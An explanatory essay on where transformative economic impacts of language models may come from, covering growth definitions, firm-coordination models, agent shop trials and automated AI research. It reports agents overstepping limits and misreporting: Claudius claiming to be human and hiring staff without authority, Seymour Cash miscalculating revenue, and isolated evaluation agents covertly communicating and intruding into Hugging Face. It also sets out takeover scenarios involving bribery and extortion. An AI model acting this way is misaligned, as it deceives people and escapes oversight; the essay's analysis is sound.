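# Where the transformative impacts of language models are likely to come from, and how they differ from the early ones

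## What makes an impact transformative

Large language models are the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. People use them to draft text, write software and look things up, and firms have begun to give them longer tasks. Economists and AI researchers disagree about whether the largest effects will come from more of these uses or from different abilities and uses.

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, that predicts how a stretch of text continues, one word or fragment of a word at a time. Developers train it by adjusting the numbers to improve its predictions on a vast body of human writing, after which it can continue almost any text roughly as a knowledgeable writer might. In *On the future of language models*, Cotton-Barratt describes two ways to get more out of such a model. Finetuning is further training that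 makes the model better at a particular kind of task. Scaffolding is ordinary software that feeds the model prompts, runs tools such as a web browser on its instructions, and adds the results to the text it is reading. Cotton-Barratt likens finetuning to on-the-job training and scaffolding to a good management structure. Together they can turn a language model into an agent, which pursues a task over many steps, using tools and acting on the results. To fix a bug in a program, for instance, an agent reads the files, edits one of them, runs the tests, reads the error message and tries again.

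### Definitions of transformative AI

The usual definition of transformative AI comes from *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016), written for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. It defines transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Karnofsky wanted a term that did not require machines to resemble people, because a system might lack most human abilities and still change the world by excelling in a few domains.

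The comparison sets a very high bar. The agricultural revolution took people from hunting and gathering to large settled civilisations, and the industrial revolution brought mechanised manufacture, a rising quality of life and unprecedented population growth. According to *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019), electricity falls short of that standard. It changed almost every part of daily life, but it did not by itself change long-run measures of human well-being as sharply as industrialisation did. Readers often underestimate how demanding the definition is. Open Philanthropy later reported that most people who encountered it misunderstood it, partly because talk of a "4th industrial revolution" sounds so similar.

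Comparing AI with historical transitions also requires a lot of judgement, so Karnofsky added a more detailed definition that AI can meet in any of three ways. It could do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing a technology that then drives such a transition. It could perform the tasks that in 2016 accounted for most full-time jobs or more than half of all wages worldwide, at about the cost of human labour. Or it could be a technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that becomes the main driver of the transition.

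The test about jobs and wages concerns what AI *can* do, whereas the rough definition depends on what happens. Suppose a system could do half the world's paid work at the same cost as human workers, but law, habit and mistrust kept it out of most workplaces for thirty years. It would meet the detailed definition as soon as it worked and the rough one decades later, if ever. Karnofsky granted that neither definition strictly implies the other, but thought AI that met the detailed one would quite likely meet the rough one too. People who expect AI to spread slowly doubt this, at least on any short timescale.

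Economists have tended to prefer a numerical threshold. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, asked whether gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, might grow by more than 30 per cent annually. According to the post that introduced the study, *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, the world economy has grown by about 3 per cent a year since 1900, and so has doubled every 20 to 30 years. At 30 per cent, it would double every two or three years.

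*A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI*, by Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, bases its threshold on total factor productivity instead. RAND describes this as the growth in output that remains after accounting for increases in hours worked and in the stock of capital. If a factory produces 2 per cent more than last year with the same staff and machines, its total factor productivity has risen by 2 per cent. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), the paper counts AI as transformative when it raises total factor productivity growth to at least three to five times its historical average. In a country where that average had been 1 per cent a year, 3 per cent would be enough. Such growth would be extraordinary by the standards of modern economic history but far below Davidson's 30 per cent, so two economists who agreed on every forecast could still disagree about whether AI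 would be transformative.

Anyone can check afterwards whether growth passed a threshold, but this test covers only what national accounts record. *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, by Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, summarises work by Coyle and Poquiz on what gross domestic product (GDP) leaves out, including digital goods that cost nothing and improvements in the quality of personalised services. A free and excellent medical adviser on every phone might barely register in GDP, and could even lower it if people paid for fewer consultations.

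Shifts of power are even harder to see in such figures. Karnofsky gives the example of AI that reduces the labour needed to interpret surveillance data. A government that replaced ten thousand analysts with software would show a modest saving in its budget, but its hold over its opponents might become permanent. Growth can also come with a dangerous concentration of control. In another study that Agrawal and colleagues summarise, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig consider whether AI could make central decision-making more efficient than markets. If it did, who controls the AI would matter far more than the growth rate.

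Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone try to make room for changes of this kind. They start from what they call practically irreversible change, meaning change that no motivated group could undo with the knowledge and resources available to it. Irreversibility alone is too weak a test, since the QWERTY keyboard layout would pass it, so they add two dimensions. Breadth is how many parts of life a change reaches, and extremity is how large the change is. This gives three levels:

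- *Narrowly transformative AI* irreversibly changes one domain, as nuclear weapons changed warfare.
- *Transformative AI* changes most important aspects of life and raises productivity across the economy, as electricity did.
- *Radically transformative AI* does all this and also radically alters the measures of human progress, as only the agricultural and industrial revolutions have done.

The scheme covers the surveillance state, which is not reflected in GDP. But its unqualified term "transformative" includes electricity, which Karnofsky's definition was meant to exclude. The levels also describe a technology's *potential*, so two people can disagree about a system's level with no observation to settle it.

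The dispute over language models is mostly about the radical level, where a transformative impact is a change comparable in scale to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Such a change is often measured as a large and lasting rise in economic growth. An early impact is an effect of using present or near-present models in existing jobs, firms and products.

### Why cheap, useful work may change little

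Cotton-Barratt estimated that in mid-2023 GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, could produce as much text as a fast human typist does in an hour for about $0.60, roughly 5 per cent of the hourly minimum wage in a rich country. Whether such low prices transform the economy depends in part on how much more of the work people want as it gets cheaper.

Economists measure this with the elasticity of demand, the percentage increase in the quantity people buy when the price falls by one per cent. If the elasticity stays constant at a value *e*, the quantity bought is proportional to the price raised to the power −*e*. A 90 per cent fall, to a tenth of the old price, therefore multiplies the quantity by 10 to the power *e*.

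If the price of a service falls to a tenth and its elasticity is 0.3, the quantity bought roughly doubles, because ten to the power 0.3 is about 2. Total spending then falls to about a fifth of what it was. The yearly tax return might have an elasticity this low, since a household needs only one. With an elasticity of 1.5, the quantity rises about 32-fold and spending about threefold. The dividing line is an elasticity of exactly 1, at which the quantity rises tenfold and spending does not change.

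In the tax-return case, the people who used to do the work may suffer badly, because their whole trade now earns a fifth of its former revenue. Cotton-Barratt accepts that this sort of automation could have serious social and political effects, but thinks it is unlikely to be directly transformative because the volume of work hardly grows.

The standard measure of buyers' gain is the area under the demand curve between the old price and the new one. At an elasticity of 0.3, the gain is about 1.1 times what buyers used to spend on the service, and at 1.5 it is about 4.3 times. If the service made up 1 per cent of national spending, the country would be better off by about 1 per cent of its income at the lower elasticity and 4 per cent at the higher. An economy growing at 3 per cent a year adds the smaller amount in under five months and the larger in about a year and a half. Both gains are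 worth having, but each comes only once. High elasticity makes an application bigger, but on these numbers one cheap service does not amount to an industrial revolution.

Elasticities do not stay constant over a tenfold fall in price. Cotton-Barratt expects demand for expert advice to rise to many times its present level and then flatten, because a person can only use so much advice. However, the calculation also considers only one market at a time. A technology that made fifty such services cheaper at once, together half the economy, would produce a gain on the order of half of national income, even if demand for each was as inelastic as demand for tax returns. (The arithmetic for a single market does not strictly hold at that scale, since incomes and wages would change too.) Low elasticity is therefore a good reason to doubt that any one application will be transformative, but a weaker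 reason to doubt that automation across the board will be.

### Output that speeds up its own production

After a one-off gain, however large, the growth rate returns to where it was. For growth to rise and stay higher, something has to keep producing gains. The obvious candidate is a feedback loop, a process whose output becomes an input to its next round. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone note that historians commonly single out the industrial revolution because it began self-sustaining growth, whereas earlier societies had only flourished for a time.

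Suppose the prices of legal advice and research both fall by 90 per cent and the quantity of each rises 32-fold. People who could never afford a lawyer now have their leases checked and their disputes settled, which improves many lives. But checking one lease doesn't make the next one cheaper to check, and eventually everyone has all the legal advice they can use. Research adds to a common stock of knowledge, which people can use without using it up. Some findings, such as a better microscope or a better statistical method, also make further research cheaper. Research on AI is the extreme case, because it can improve the systems doing the research. Software falls in between, since much of it only serves its users but some is used to build more software.

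*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) points out that arguably most technologies have a loop of this kind, and that what matters is how strong it is. If a new tool makes research 10 per cent more productive, the resulting discoveries add a further 5 per cent, and those add another 2.5, the additions shrink towards nothing and the total settles near 20 per cent. If the additions instead grow, running 10, 11, 12.1 and so on, progress accelerates until some outside limit stops it. The paper expresses the boundary between these cases as a condition on elasticities.

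History gives some reason for caution about which side of the boundary research falls on. Cunningham and colleagues read the evidence as showing that, in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, a 1 per cent larger stock of ideas has raised the output of new ideas by well under 1 per cent, and steady progress has needed ever more research effort. If this pattern holds, a single fall in the price of research would speed up growth only temporarily, though perhaps for a long time. Growth would stay high only if the AI doing the research kept getting better or more plentiful.

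AI researchers would also need other inputs, such as laboratories and computing power. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input to production can replace another. When it is below one, the scarcer input limits output. For example, adding more AI chemists would achieve little in a building with only three fume cupboards.

### Measuring what the models can do

Any claim that AI is speeding up its own improvement requires a measure of the models' capabilities, and Cunningham and colleagues name two common ones. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines a model's results on many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single score. The time horizon, from the evaluation organisation METR, is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A model with a two-hour horizon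 at 50 per cent succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, regardless of how long the model takes.

Cunningham and colleagues warn that both measures have flaws, and neither measures economic impact. A model might score higher on either one by getting better at programming and other easily checked work, without becoming more useful in most ordinary jobs.

### Five views of where the change will come from

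Cotton-Barratt puts the most weight on automating research and executive capacity, which is the ability to see how things should be different, plan how to change them, and carry out those plans. Others expect AI research done by AI to come first, with models improving their successors so fast that this overtakes every other use. Some expect the gains to come through science at large, in fields such as medicine and materials as well as computing. Others think the largest effects will follow when AI does a large share of ordinary paid work across the economy, most of which has nothing to do with research. And some expect large change only through slow diffusion, as firms and households adopt the technology and make the organisational changes it requires, however capable the models become in the meantime.

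## The view that executive capacity and research matter more than the early applications

On 21 December 2023, Owen Cotton-Barratt posted *On the future of language models* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who study how to do the most good. He did not work directly with language models and presented the essay as his considered guesses. He thought the models of that year could already change a great deal of ordinary work, but that automating research and executive capacity would change far more and be harder to do.

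### A workforce of slightly drunk experts

Cotton-Barratt compares language models to a large workforce of fairly expert people who work very fast for a tiny fraction of the minimum wage. They all work from home, are expensive to train for a new role, and are a bit drunk. The drunkenness represents unreliability, since language models half-remember facts and occasionally invent them. He also considers comparing them to interns, which better conveys how little a model knows about the particular job. But interns look things up, whereas a model on its own mostly relies on memory.

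The picture of a language model as a drunk expert implies that models will first take over work where mistakes do little harm. Such a model can usefully suggest ten questions for a patient to ask a surgeon, because the patient can ignore the bad ones, but it should not give the anaesthetic. It is also unreliable over long chains of reasoning. If each step has a 98 per cent chance of being right, a chain of fifty steps will be right only about 36 per cent of the time. Because retraining is expensive, the early uses should be ones where the same model can serve many customers.

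He thought three kinds of work were both important and suited to language models. The first is expert advice, which includes teaching, medicine, law and coaching. People who cannot afford a professional may well prefer advice with occasional errors to no advice. The second is software engineering, which suits language models because code is a kind of language and because developers can test whether a program works, giving training a clear target. The third is management, by which he meant overseeing established systems and keeping them running, through tasks such as chasing late projects, reordering stock, answering customers and applying the standard rules of a government office.

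He ranked management as the most important of these because it would extend automation from tasks a programmer can specify exactly to much looser ones. He also expected it to be harder than giving advice. An error rate that is tolerable in a tutor would be ruinous in a payroll department, and fitting an automated manager into an organisation of people takes time and experiment.

Cotton-Barratt thought that advice, software and management together might change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, though probably not radically more. Even these early applications could therefore together be transformative by Karnofsky's definition. Cotton-Barratt claimed that research and executive capacity could change the world considerably more.

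### Why the larger prizes are harder

People can only use so much legal advice, but a single company or government could find work for a million automated researchers or executives. Cotton-Barratt therefore expected these two capabilities to prompt something closer to a race than the others would. New research can also raise growth repeatedly, most directly when it is about AI.

Executive work and research both require keeping many things in mind at once, so drunkenness is more of a handicap. The most valuable parts also have no script. Cotton-Barratt compares them to having to "stare into the void until you have a vision" that suits the world, and then putting it into words. Language models are at their best when they have a script to follow. They also do a limited amount of computation for each token, so really new thinking has to extend over many tokens, and they may entirely lack some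 of the mental steps that people take.

Slow and unclear feedback also makes it harder to train models for executive work. A programmer finds out within seconds whether a test passes, while a company that enters a new market may wait years to learn whether it was a good idea, and even then may not know why. Developers can therefore train a model on millions of coding exercises, but not on the results of launching millions of companies.

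Cotton-Barratt wasn't sure how serious these obstacles were. He thought a model that could match intuitive judgement by reasoning everything out in words might be transformative even if it were a hundred times slower. But he put the price of an hour's typing at $0.60, so a hundred times as much text would cost $60, an ordinary professional rate. His argument therefore holds only if prices fall, or if speed and the ability to run many models at once are worth paying for.

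### How the account looks in late 2026

The early applications arrived in roughly the expected order. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, observe that the first widely adopted systems produced chat, images and short pieces of code, all of which people can check in seconds. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, a Google DeepMind paper on AI and the structure of firms, collect evidence from many sources. On GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark of work from 44 occupations, leading models equalled or beat experienced professionals on 48 to 71 per cent of well-defined tasks. In a comparison by Vals AI, commercial legal tools were more accurate than practising lawyers at legal research, by 80 per cent to 71, but trailed them by nine points on tasks that required judgement about context.

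Management has lagged, as he predicted. Imas and colleagues report steady or rising demand for experienced managers who can direct complex work across teams. Hierarchies may be getting thinner, though. Imas and colleagues cite findings by Kim and Koning, and by Ewens and Giroud, that start-ups built around AI employ about 25 per cent fewer people than comparable firms and have roughly 15 per cent lower shares of managers and entry-level workers. *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital* (2026) cites evidence from more than 3,100 firms that public companies cut layers of management after adopting AI. This doesn't show that software is doing the managing, because managers who spend less time on reports and scheduling can supervise more people.

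Mathematics fits Cotton-Barratt's predicted order badly. He expected research, which includes mathematics, to come later than management. But by September 2026 developers were running thousands of agents in parallel on open mathematical problems, according to Imas and colleagues. Nine months earlier, agents in Anthropic's shop trial, described below, were still having trouble running a shop from an office fridge. A mathematician or a proof-checking program can establish whether a proof is right, but there is no such test for good management. Cotton-Barratt had used the same point to explain why software would come early, and it has predicted the order better than his division between early and later areas.

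Cotton-Barratt argued that a foundation model, one trained only to continue human text, should improve more slowly as it approaches the best human work, because it learns by imitation. He therefore thought it a mistake to extend the trend from GPT-2 to GPT-4 far into the superhuman range. He allowed that models might get past this limit through finetuning on tasks with a clear measure of success, or through scaffolding that gives them time to reflect.

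Imas and colleagues describe current systems as jagged, often better than human experts in one domain and worse in another. This doesn't refute his claim about pure imitation, since developers now do much more than train models to imitate. But the claim is less useful for forecasting now that the techniques he treated as possible exceptions have become normal practice. The evidence better supports his doubt that finetuning would soon produce superhuman performance on open-ended tasks such as building a profitable company. On expert tests by the firm Mercor, models reached 67 per cent on one-shot tasks but 24 per cent on work with many steps. In research engineering tests from 2024 and 2025, AI scored four times as high as human experts over two hours and half as high over 32 to 48 hours. Newer models will have changed these scores, but the gap between short and long work is more informative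 than the scores themselves.

He also expected a period in which people working with AI would outperform either alone, and so far that looks right. Imas and colleagues cite an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues in which individuals with AI matched the quality of two-person human teams. EconoTimes' *AI's Economic Impact May Turn on Two Capability Thresholds*, published in November 2026, describes how Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at work, ran projects with Claude Fable 5.2. The AIs acting as critics, fact-checkers and judges found errors and proposed fixes, but none assessed whether a project was too long, repetitive or dull, so Mollick had to decide that himself. This is one user's experience, but Cotton-Barratt expected that kind of judgement to be difficult.

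Cotton-Barratt estimated, without much confidence, that near-full automation of research and executive capacity was most likely 5 to 15 years away. Counting from his post, that means late 2028 to late 2038, so it is too early to judge his estimate. EconoTimes reports a survey in which about 40 per cent of researchers who actively use AI expected models to conduct whole research projects without human direction by 2030. People who use AI heavily may be unusually optimistic about it, and carrying out a project is easier than deciding which projects a laboratory should spend the next ten years on. The survey also doesn't cover running organisations.

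### Managing a process and deciding what to do

In a bakery, the manager works towards aims the owner has set by ordering flour, drawing up the rota, handling complaints and noticing when the oven is running cold. The owner decided that the town needed a bakery, borrowed the money and signed the lease. When the nearby offices empty out, she decides to supply restaurants instead, finds the first three customers and drops the plan for a second shop. She has to choose the bakery's aims and keep pursuing them when a bank, a supplier and a planning officer all say no.

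Executive capacity is a business owner's ability to decide what to do and see it through, and a system could have only part of it. A chatbot can already produce a plausible plan for a wholesale bakery in a minute. It is much harder to know whether a particular town wants one, or to persist sensibly through six months of setbacks. Cotton-Barratt calls the full ability the central thing that leads to new things getting done, and imagines large autonomous companies building increasingly complex things.

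A reader commenting on *On the future of language models* argues that executive capacity and research are basically the same thing. Both involve making predictions from what one already knows, choosing experiments that resolve the important uncertainties, and using resources to gain more resources. In the commenter's view, a kind of taste limits both, and people acquire it slowly and find it hard to pass on. If the commenter is right, progress on one should carry over to the other. Mathematics is a poor test of this idea, since a mathematician can take up a famous problem without having to choose an aim.

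### What copyable managers could do to firms

Good managers are scarce, and each can supervise only so many people. If software could do their work, a company could copy its best manager a thousand times for the price of the computing. This bears on the economist Ronald Coase's 1937 question of why one giant firm doesn't employ everyone. The usual answer is that large organisations are hard to coordinate, because messages lose detail as they pass between people, people have limited attention, and departments pursue their own interests.

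Imas and colleagues build this answer into a model. Every worker, human or AI, has some competence at particular tasks and a separate ability to coordinate with others. In their worked example, output per worker in a firm of *m* workers is

*L* × e^(1.75*m*/(1+*m*)) × (1+*m*)^(*c*−1),

where *L* is the firm's competence and *c* its average coordination. The middle term is the gain from dividing up the work, which rises quickly and then levels off. The last term is the cost of coordinating, which keeps growing with size as long as *c* is below 1. Output per worker therefore peaks at a best size of 1.75/(1−*c*) − 1.

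Competence does not appear in the formula for the best firm size, so doubling *L* doubles output but leaves the best size unchanged. The best size does depend on coordination, rising from 6 workers at *c* = 0.75 to 34 at 0.95 and 174 at 0.99. At *c* = 1 there is no best size, because a bigger firm always produces more per worker. Above 1, output per worker grows without limit as the firm grows.

A firm's competence, *L*, depends on how its workers' skills combine. It is the harmonic mean of the firm's average skills, so a low average in one skill reduces it sharply. In the example, coders score 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and writers have the reverse scores. A coder alone has a competence of only 1.8, but a team with equal numbers of each averages 5 on both skills and has a competence of 5. An AI that scored 3 on both would have a competence of 3, so it would beat each of these people individually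 and still produce less per worker than the mixed team, given equal coordination. Tests that compare one model with one person don't measure this benefit of combining skills.

The example also includes two human coordinators, who are poor at both tasks but have a coordination score of 0.97. When Imas and colleagues add an AI that matches the average person, everyone keeps a job but wages fall, from 4.15 to 2.90 for coders and writers and from 2.41 to 1.30 for coordinators. If the AI becomes better than every human at both tasks but no better at coordinating, AI firms stay at about seven copies of the AI, and the human coordinators, who had earned less than the specialists, now earn more. If the AI's coordination score passes 1 instead, a single AI firm takes over the large market and some coordinators lose their jobs.

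In the paper, job losses are gradual when firms employ people and AI together and slowly change the mix. They are sudden when all-human firms compete with all-AI firms, because the human firms all become unprofitable at the same point. EconoTimes simplifies this into two thresholds, with gradual effects from better task skills and abrupt ones from better coordination. But in one of the paper's examples, coordination stays fixed and better task skills alone produce the sudden loss. In another, the sudden loss happens at a coordination of about 0.85, well short of 1, and employment of specialists drops from twelve to zero. The jump from many small firms to one enormous one does depend on coordination crossing 1.

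The argument depends heavily on the assumptions that firms can rent any number of AI copies at a fixed price, that every firm breaks even, and that competition selects whichever arrangement of firms creates the most total surplus. But a firm that wanted a billion copies would surely drive up the price of computing. Imas and colleagues prove the jump to a single dominant firm only in the limit of an infinitely large market. They stress that these outcomes are scenarios, and expect regulation, rival AI providers, limited capacity and rigid contracts to impede them.

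Present systems seem to be a long way from the threshold. Imas and colleagues cite estimates by Toby Ord in which the output of a group of agents grows as its size raised to a power between 0.48 and 0.68. Ten times as many agents would then produce only about three to five times as much. These estimates leave out the benefit of finishing sooner, which may still make a group worth having. Noam Brown, of OpenAI, attributed less than 10 per cent of recent breakthroughs to coordination among agents and the rest to single agents working for longer. Coordination could improve faster than it has so far, but there are few early signs of the jump.

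It is also unclear whether better coordination would favour large firms. A firm does work itself when buying it from others would be more trouble, so its size depends on how the cost of coordinating internally compares with the cost of using the market. AI agents could reduce both costs. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2026), in *The Coasean singularity?*, expect agents to make markets much cheaper to use, since they can search for and compare suppliers without tiring. *The Headless Firm* (2026) goes further and argues that large integrated firms become optional, with small companies sending work out to specialised agents. Its prediction depends on those small companies keeping their bargaining power, which they might lose if the companies that supply the models charge more.

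There may also be a limit to how far coordination costs can fall. *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital* assumes that some consequential decisions still need a person, so each subordinate takes up some minimum share of a manager's attention. If that minimum were 2 per cent, no manager could oversee more than fifty people, however good the software. Organisations would become flatter, but only up to a point. How far coordination costs fall therefore depends largely on whether agents can take the consequential decisions too.

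### Agents that run a shop

A few experiments have put agents in charge of a small business. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), run with the AI safety evaluation company Andon Labs, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 manage a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop had a small refrigerator, some stackable baskets and an iPad for self-checkout. The agent had to maintain the stock, set prices and avoid bankruptcy. It lost money. Staff talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss, and at one point it claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

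In a second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5 took over. Claudius received customer-management software, a web browser and a stock list showing what it had paid for each item. The business spread to New York and London, and weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. People still delivered the goods, stacked the shelves and checked every purchase before payment.

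One of the most useful changes was a rule requiring Claudius to look up costs and delivery times before quoting a price. Claudius then quoted higher prices and longer waits, but they were realistic. A clothing agent called Clothius also did well, and Anthropic attributes this partly to a clear division of roles.

The attempt to automate the executive went much worse. Anthropic gave Claudius a chief executive, another copy of Claude named Seymour Cash, to set targets and approve financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent, but Cash tripled the number of refunds and doubled store credits, which give up all of the revenue from a sale, while a discount gives up only part. Cash refused more than a hundred requests for lenient treatment of customers but approved about eight times as many. In one message it reported revenue of $2,649.20 against a target of $15,000 and miscalculated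 the difference by $63.55. On some nights the two agents had long exchanges about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic concluded that the shop may have made money despite its chief executive.

Anthropic notes that Cash shared many of Claudius's blind spots because both ran on the same underlying model. A company that makes a thousand copies of a good manager also copies that manager's mistakes, and nobody there is likely to notice them. Human organisations get some protection because people are wrong about different things.

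Other failures came from not knowing about the world outside the shop. Both agents were ready to fix a price in advance for January onions until an employee pointed out that a 1958 American law bans onion futures. When someone reported thefts, Claudius tried to hire that person as a security officer, though it had no authority to do so, and offered $10 an hour, which was below California's minimum wage. It also accepted an unsupported claim about a vote and announced that an employee called Mihir was the real chief executive. Anthropic suspects that training the models to be helpful made them behave like a friend who wants to be nice.

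The trial fits Cotton-Barratt's distinction fairly well, since written procedures improved the day-to-day running while the agent meant to provide direction added little. But it is weak evidence. Anthropic changed the models, tools and instructions in overlapping stages, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. The customers were AI company employees trying to trick the shopkeeper, and some of the improvement came after they lost interest. The models are also old now, and there is no reason to assume that newer ones would make the same mistakes.

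Simulations allow more repetition. Andon Labs' Vending-Bench tests whether an agent can run a simulated shop coherently over a long period, and Imas and colleagues cite it along with Project Vend as evidence that AI-run stores get worse over time without substantial scaffolding. Anthropic cautions that simulations have limits, because much of what went wrong in its shop was too strange for anyone to have included in one. A more recent trial tested trading. Digital Commerce 360 (2026) reports that in April Anthropic published Project Deal, a pilot of agents in ecommerce, again with volunteers from its own staff. All these trials mostly test management, with a little executive work. None has required an agent to spot an opportunity, raise the money and build something new.

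### Power without staff

A person who wants to do something large, good or bad, normally needs the help of many others. A general needs officers, and a company director needs department heads. These people can refuse, resign, leak documents to the press or work slowly, so the need for their consent limits what anyone at the top can do. Automated staff would remove much of this limit, because whoever controlled the computers could run a huge organisation without persuading anyone that its purpose was decent.

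One of the risks Cotton-Barratt lists is a "coercive singleton", a single actor that gains enough power to take control from everyone else. It could be a person, an AI system, or an institution made of either or both. His example is an actor that keeps the results of automated research to itself. Automated executives would make those results easier to exploit, because the actor could apply them in many industries at once without recruiting anyone.

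The giant firm in Imas and colleagues' model is a poor guide to this danger because it has little power over its customers. A rival could enter the market at any moment, so the firm only breaks even. The worry about power applies when rivals can't enter freely, for instance because one company has the best model and won't sell it, or because a government can shut its competitors down. Cheap agents could also spread power more widely. Catalini and colleagues expect a single individual to be able to operate at the scale of a traditional start-up. Whether power concentrates or spreads depends a good deal on who can get access to the strongest systems, and on what terms.

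Executive capacity could also leave no human in command. Cotton-Barratt links it to AI takeover because it means having a view about how the world should be different and acting on it. Odd preferences matter little in a system that only answers questions, but an automated executive with aims its makers did not intend could raise money, recruit help and get around people who stood in its way. He imagines early versions running something like a mafia, using bribery and extortion to build up power. Later, many agents with slightly wrong aims might end up in most positions of influence without any dramatic seizure of power.

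On this view, how developers produce agency matters a great deal. If it comes from scaffolding, the goal and plans are ordinary text that people can read and change. If developers instead repeatedly reward a model for getting results, they may end up with a capable agent whose real aims nobody knows. Cotton-Barratt recommended avoiding that kind of selection wherever possible. Developers don't seem to have followed this advice closely, since Imas and colleagues discuss OpenAI researchers' efforts to train many agents to work together.

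An incident in July 2026 is relevant to both coordination and control. About 1,200 supposedly isolated agents in a cybersecurity evaluation found a way to communicate, exchanged some 70,000 messages on an improvised board, and mounted a 700-agent intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Imas and colleagues call this a breakdown of alignment, since the agents acted on false shared beliefs about how the evaluation would grade them instead of doing their assigned tasks. That reading is fair, but the agents also coordinated effectively in the intrusion. The paper's model assumes that copies can pursue a common objective, but it does not guarantee that the objective will be their owner's.

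### Authority, liability and trust

Many people will find all this far-fetched because somebody has to be responsible. A company needs people who can sign contracts, answer to a court and go to prison. Banks lend to founders they trust, and patients want a doctor who can be barred from practising. If Claudius had completed its onion contract, no judge would have summoned Claudius. According to this objection, AI may prepare nearly every decision in a firm, but people will still make the important ones, and the firm can move no faster than they can.

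Catalini and colleagues argue in economic terms that the cost of getting AI to do something keeps falling, while the cost of checking what it did falls much less because it depends on human time and experience. Once agents take on long and risky tasks, the scarce resource is the capacity to check their work and accept the blame if it goes wrong. If a business makes 4,000 decisions a day and a careful reviewer can handle 40, it needs 100 reviewers, and adding agents would not reduce that number.

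The best reply, from the same paper, is that people may not keep checking AI's work for long. Junior staff learn to judge work by doing it, so a firm that automates junior jobs trains fewer of its future reviewers. Senior staff who write down what they know help train their own replacements. A firm that checks less than its competitors can move faster and keep the profits, while much of the harm from undetected errors falls on others. Catalini and colleagues warn against having AI check AI, because the two may share blind spots, much as Seymour Cash and Claudius did.

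Junior work may already be eroding. Imas and colleagues cite studies in which junior employment in exposed occupations fell by between 7.7 and 19 per cent, mostly through reduced hiring, while senior employment held up. We can only guess whether this will leave a shortage of experienced reviewers in ten years, and firms that expect one could pay to train people. The pressure to check less seems harder to resist. An executive who approves nine hundred agent proposals in a morning is legally in charge but isn't really reviewing them.

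Law and custom can slow this down considerably, especially in medicine, banking and government, where regulators can require a named person. But if an insurer agreed to cover an agent's mistakes for a reasonable premium, a firm would have one less reason to keep a person in the role. The objection is therefore a good reason to expect automated executives to spread unevenly and later than the technology allows, starting where mistakes are easy to correct.

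A rule that a human must be in charge makes it harder for an AI system to take over, but it does much less to prevent the concentration of power, because it allows one human to be in charge of a million agents. Large organisations have always had checks because many people in the middle could say no, and a law that requires a responsible person at the top does nothing to keep those people.

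## The view that AI research on AI comes first

Some researchers expect the decisive use of language models to be inside the laboratories that develop them, before anything comparable happens in the wider economy. They expect this because an automated AI researcher would need little besides computers, data and a problem to work on, and would work for the company that built it. An automated executive, by contrast, would need banks, customers and officials to deal with it.

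*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) gives several reasons why AI research and development (R&D) might be automated first. Almost all of the work is digital, and much of it has a clear measure of success, such as how quickly a program runs. A company that automated it would gain a large advantage over its rivals. AI companies also know their own work better than they know a hospital's or a law firm's, and have far more data on it. Its authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. Pachocki and Clark work for companies that benefit when investors believe their models will soon improve themselves, but the paper's main recommendation is that governments monitor and restrain those companies.

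### From Good's machine to a software explosion

The idea is much older than language models. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity. He argued that since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, and "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion".

Sixty years later, in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson asked the narrower question of whether automated research could produce an intelligence explosion through better software alone, including training methods and data as well as code. Better chips require factories and take years to reach a data centre, whereas a laboratory can use a better model in its own research almost as soon as training ends.

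Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that packs years of advances into months or less. As models get better at research, a laboratory gains a larger and faster automated workforce. That workforce builds models that are more capable or cheaper to run, which enlarges the workforce again.

Chan and colleagues estimate the size of this workforce from tokens, the fragments of text that models produce. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about ten trillion tokens a day, and in one set of research tests, models used about 500,000 in a run of up to eight hours. Dividing the first number by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, while the leading companies now employ thousands. Chan and colleagues say their estimate could be ten times too high or too low. It also assumes that systems as good as expert researchers would need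 no more computing power than today's, and that OpenAI would stop serving customers to free up its computers.

### The core feedback loop

A huge workforce is not enough to make progress accelerate, since each new discovery might take far more work than the last. Cunningham and colleagues model which of these effects is stronger.

Their loop begins with algorithmic efficiency, *A*, which doubles when a new training method halves the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability. By one measure, based on the training time needed to match OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2, efficiency rose 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. Higher efficiency raises capabilities, *C*, because a laboratory that can train last year's model for half the price can train a better one for the original price. More capable models then help researchers find the next improvement in algorithms, which raises *A* again.

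Past discoveries can also directly make new ones easier, by providing better tools, or harder, because researchers have already made the easy improvements.

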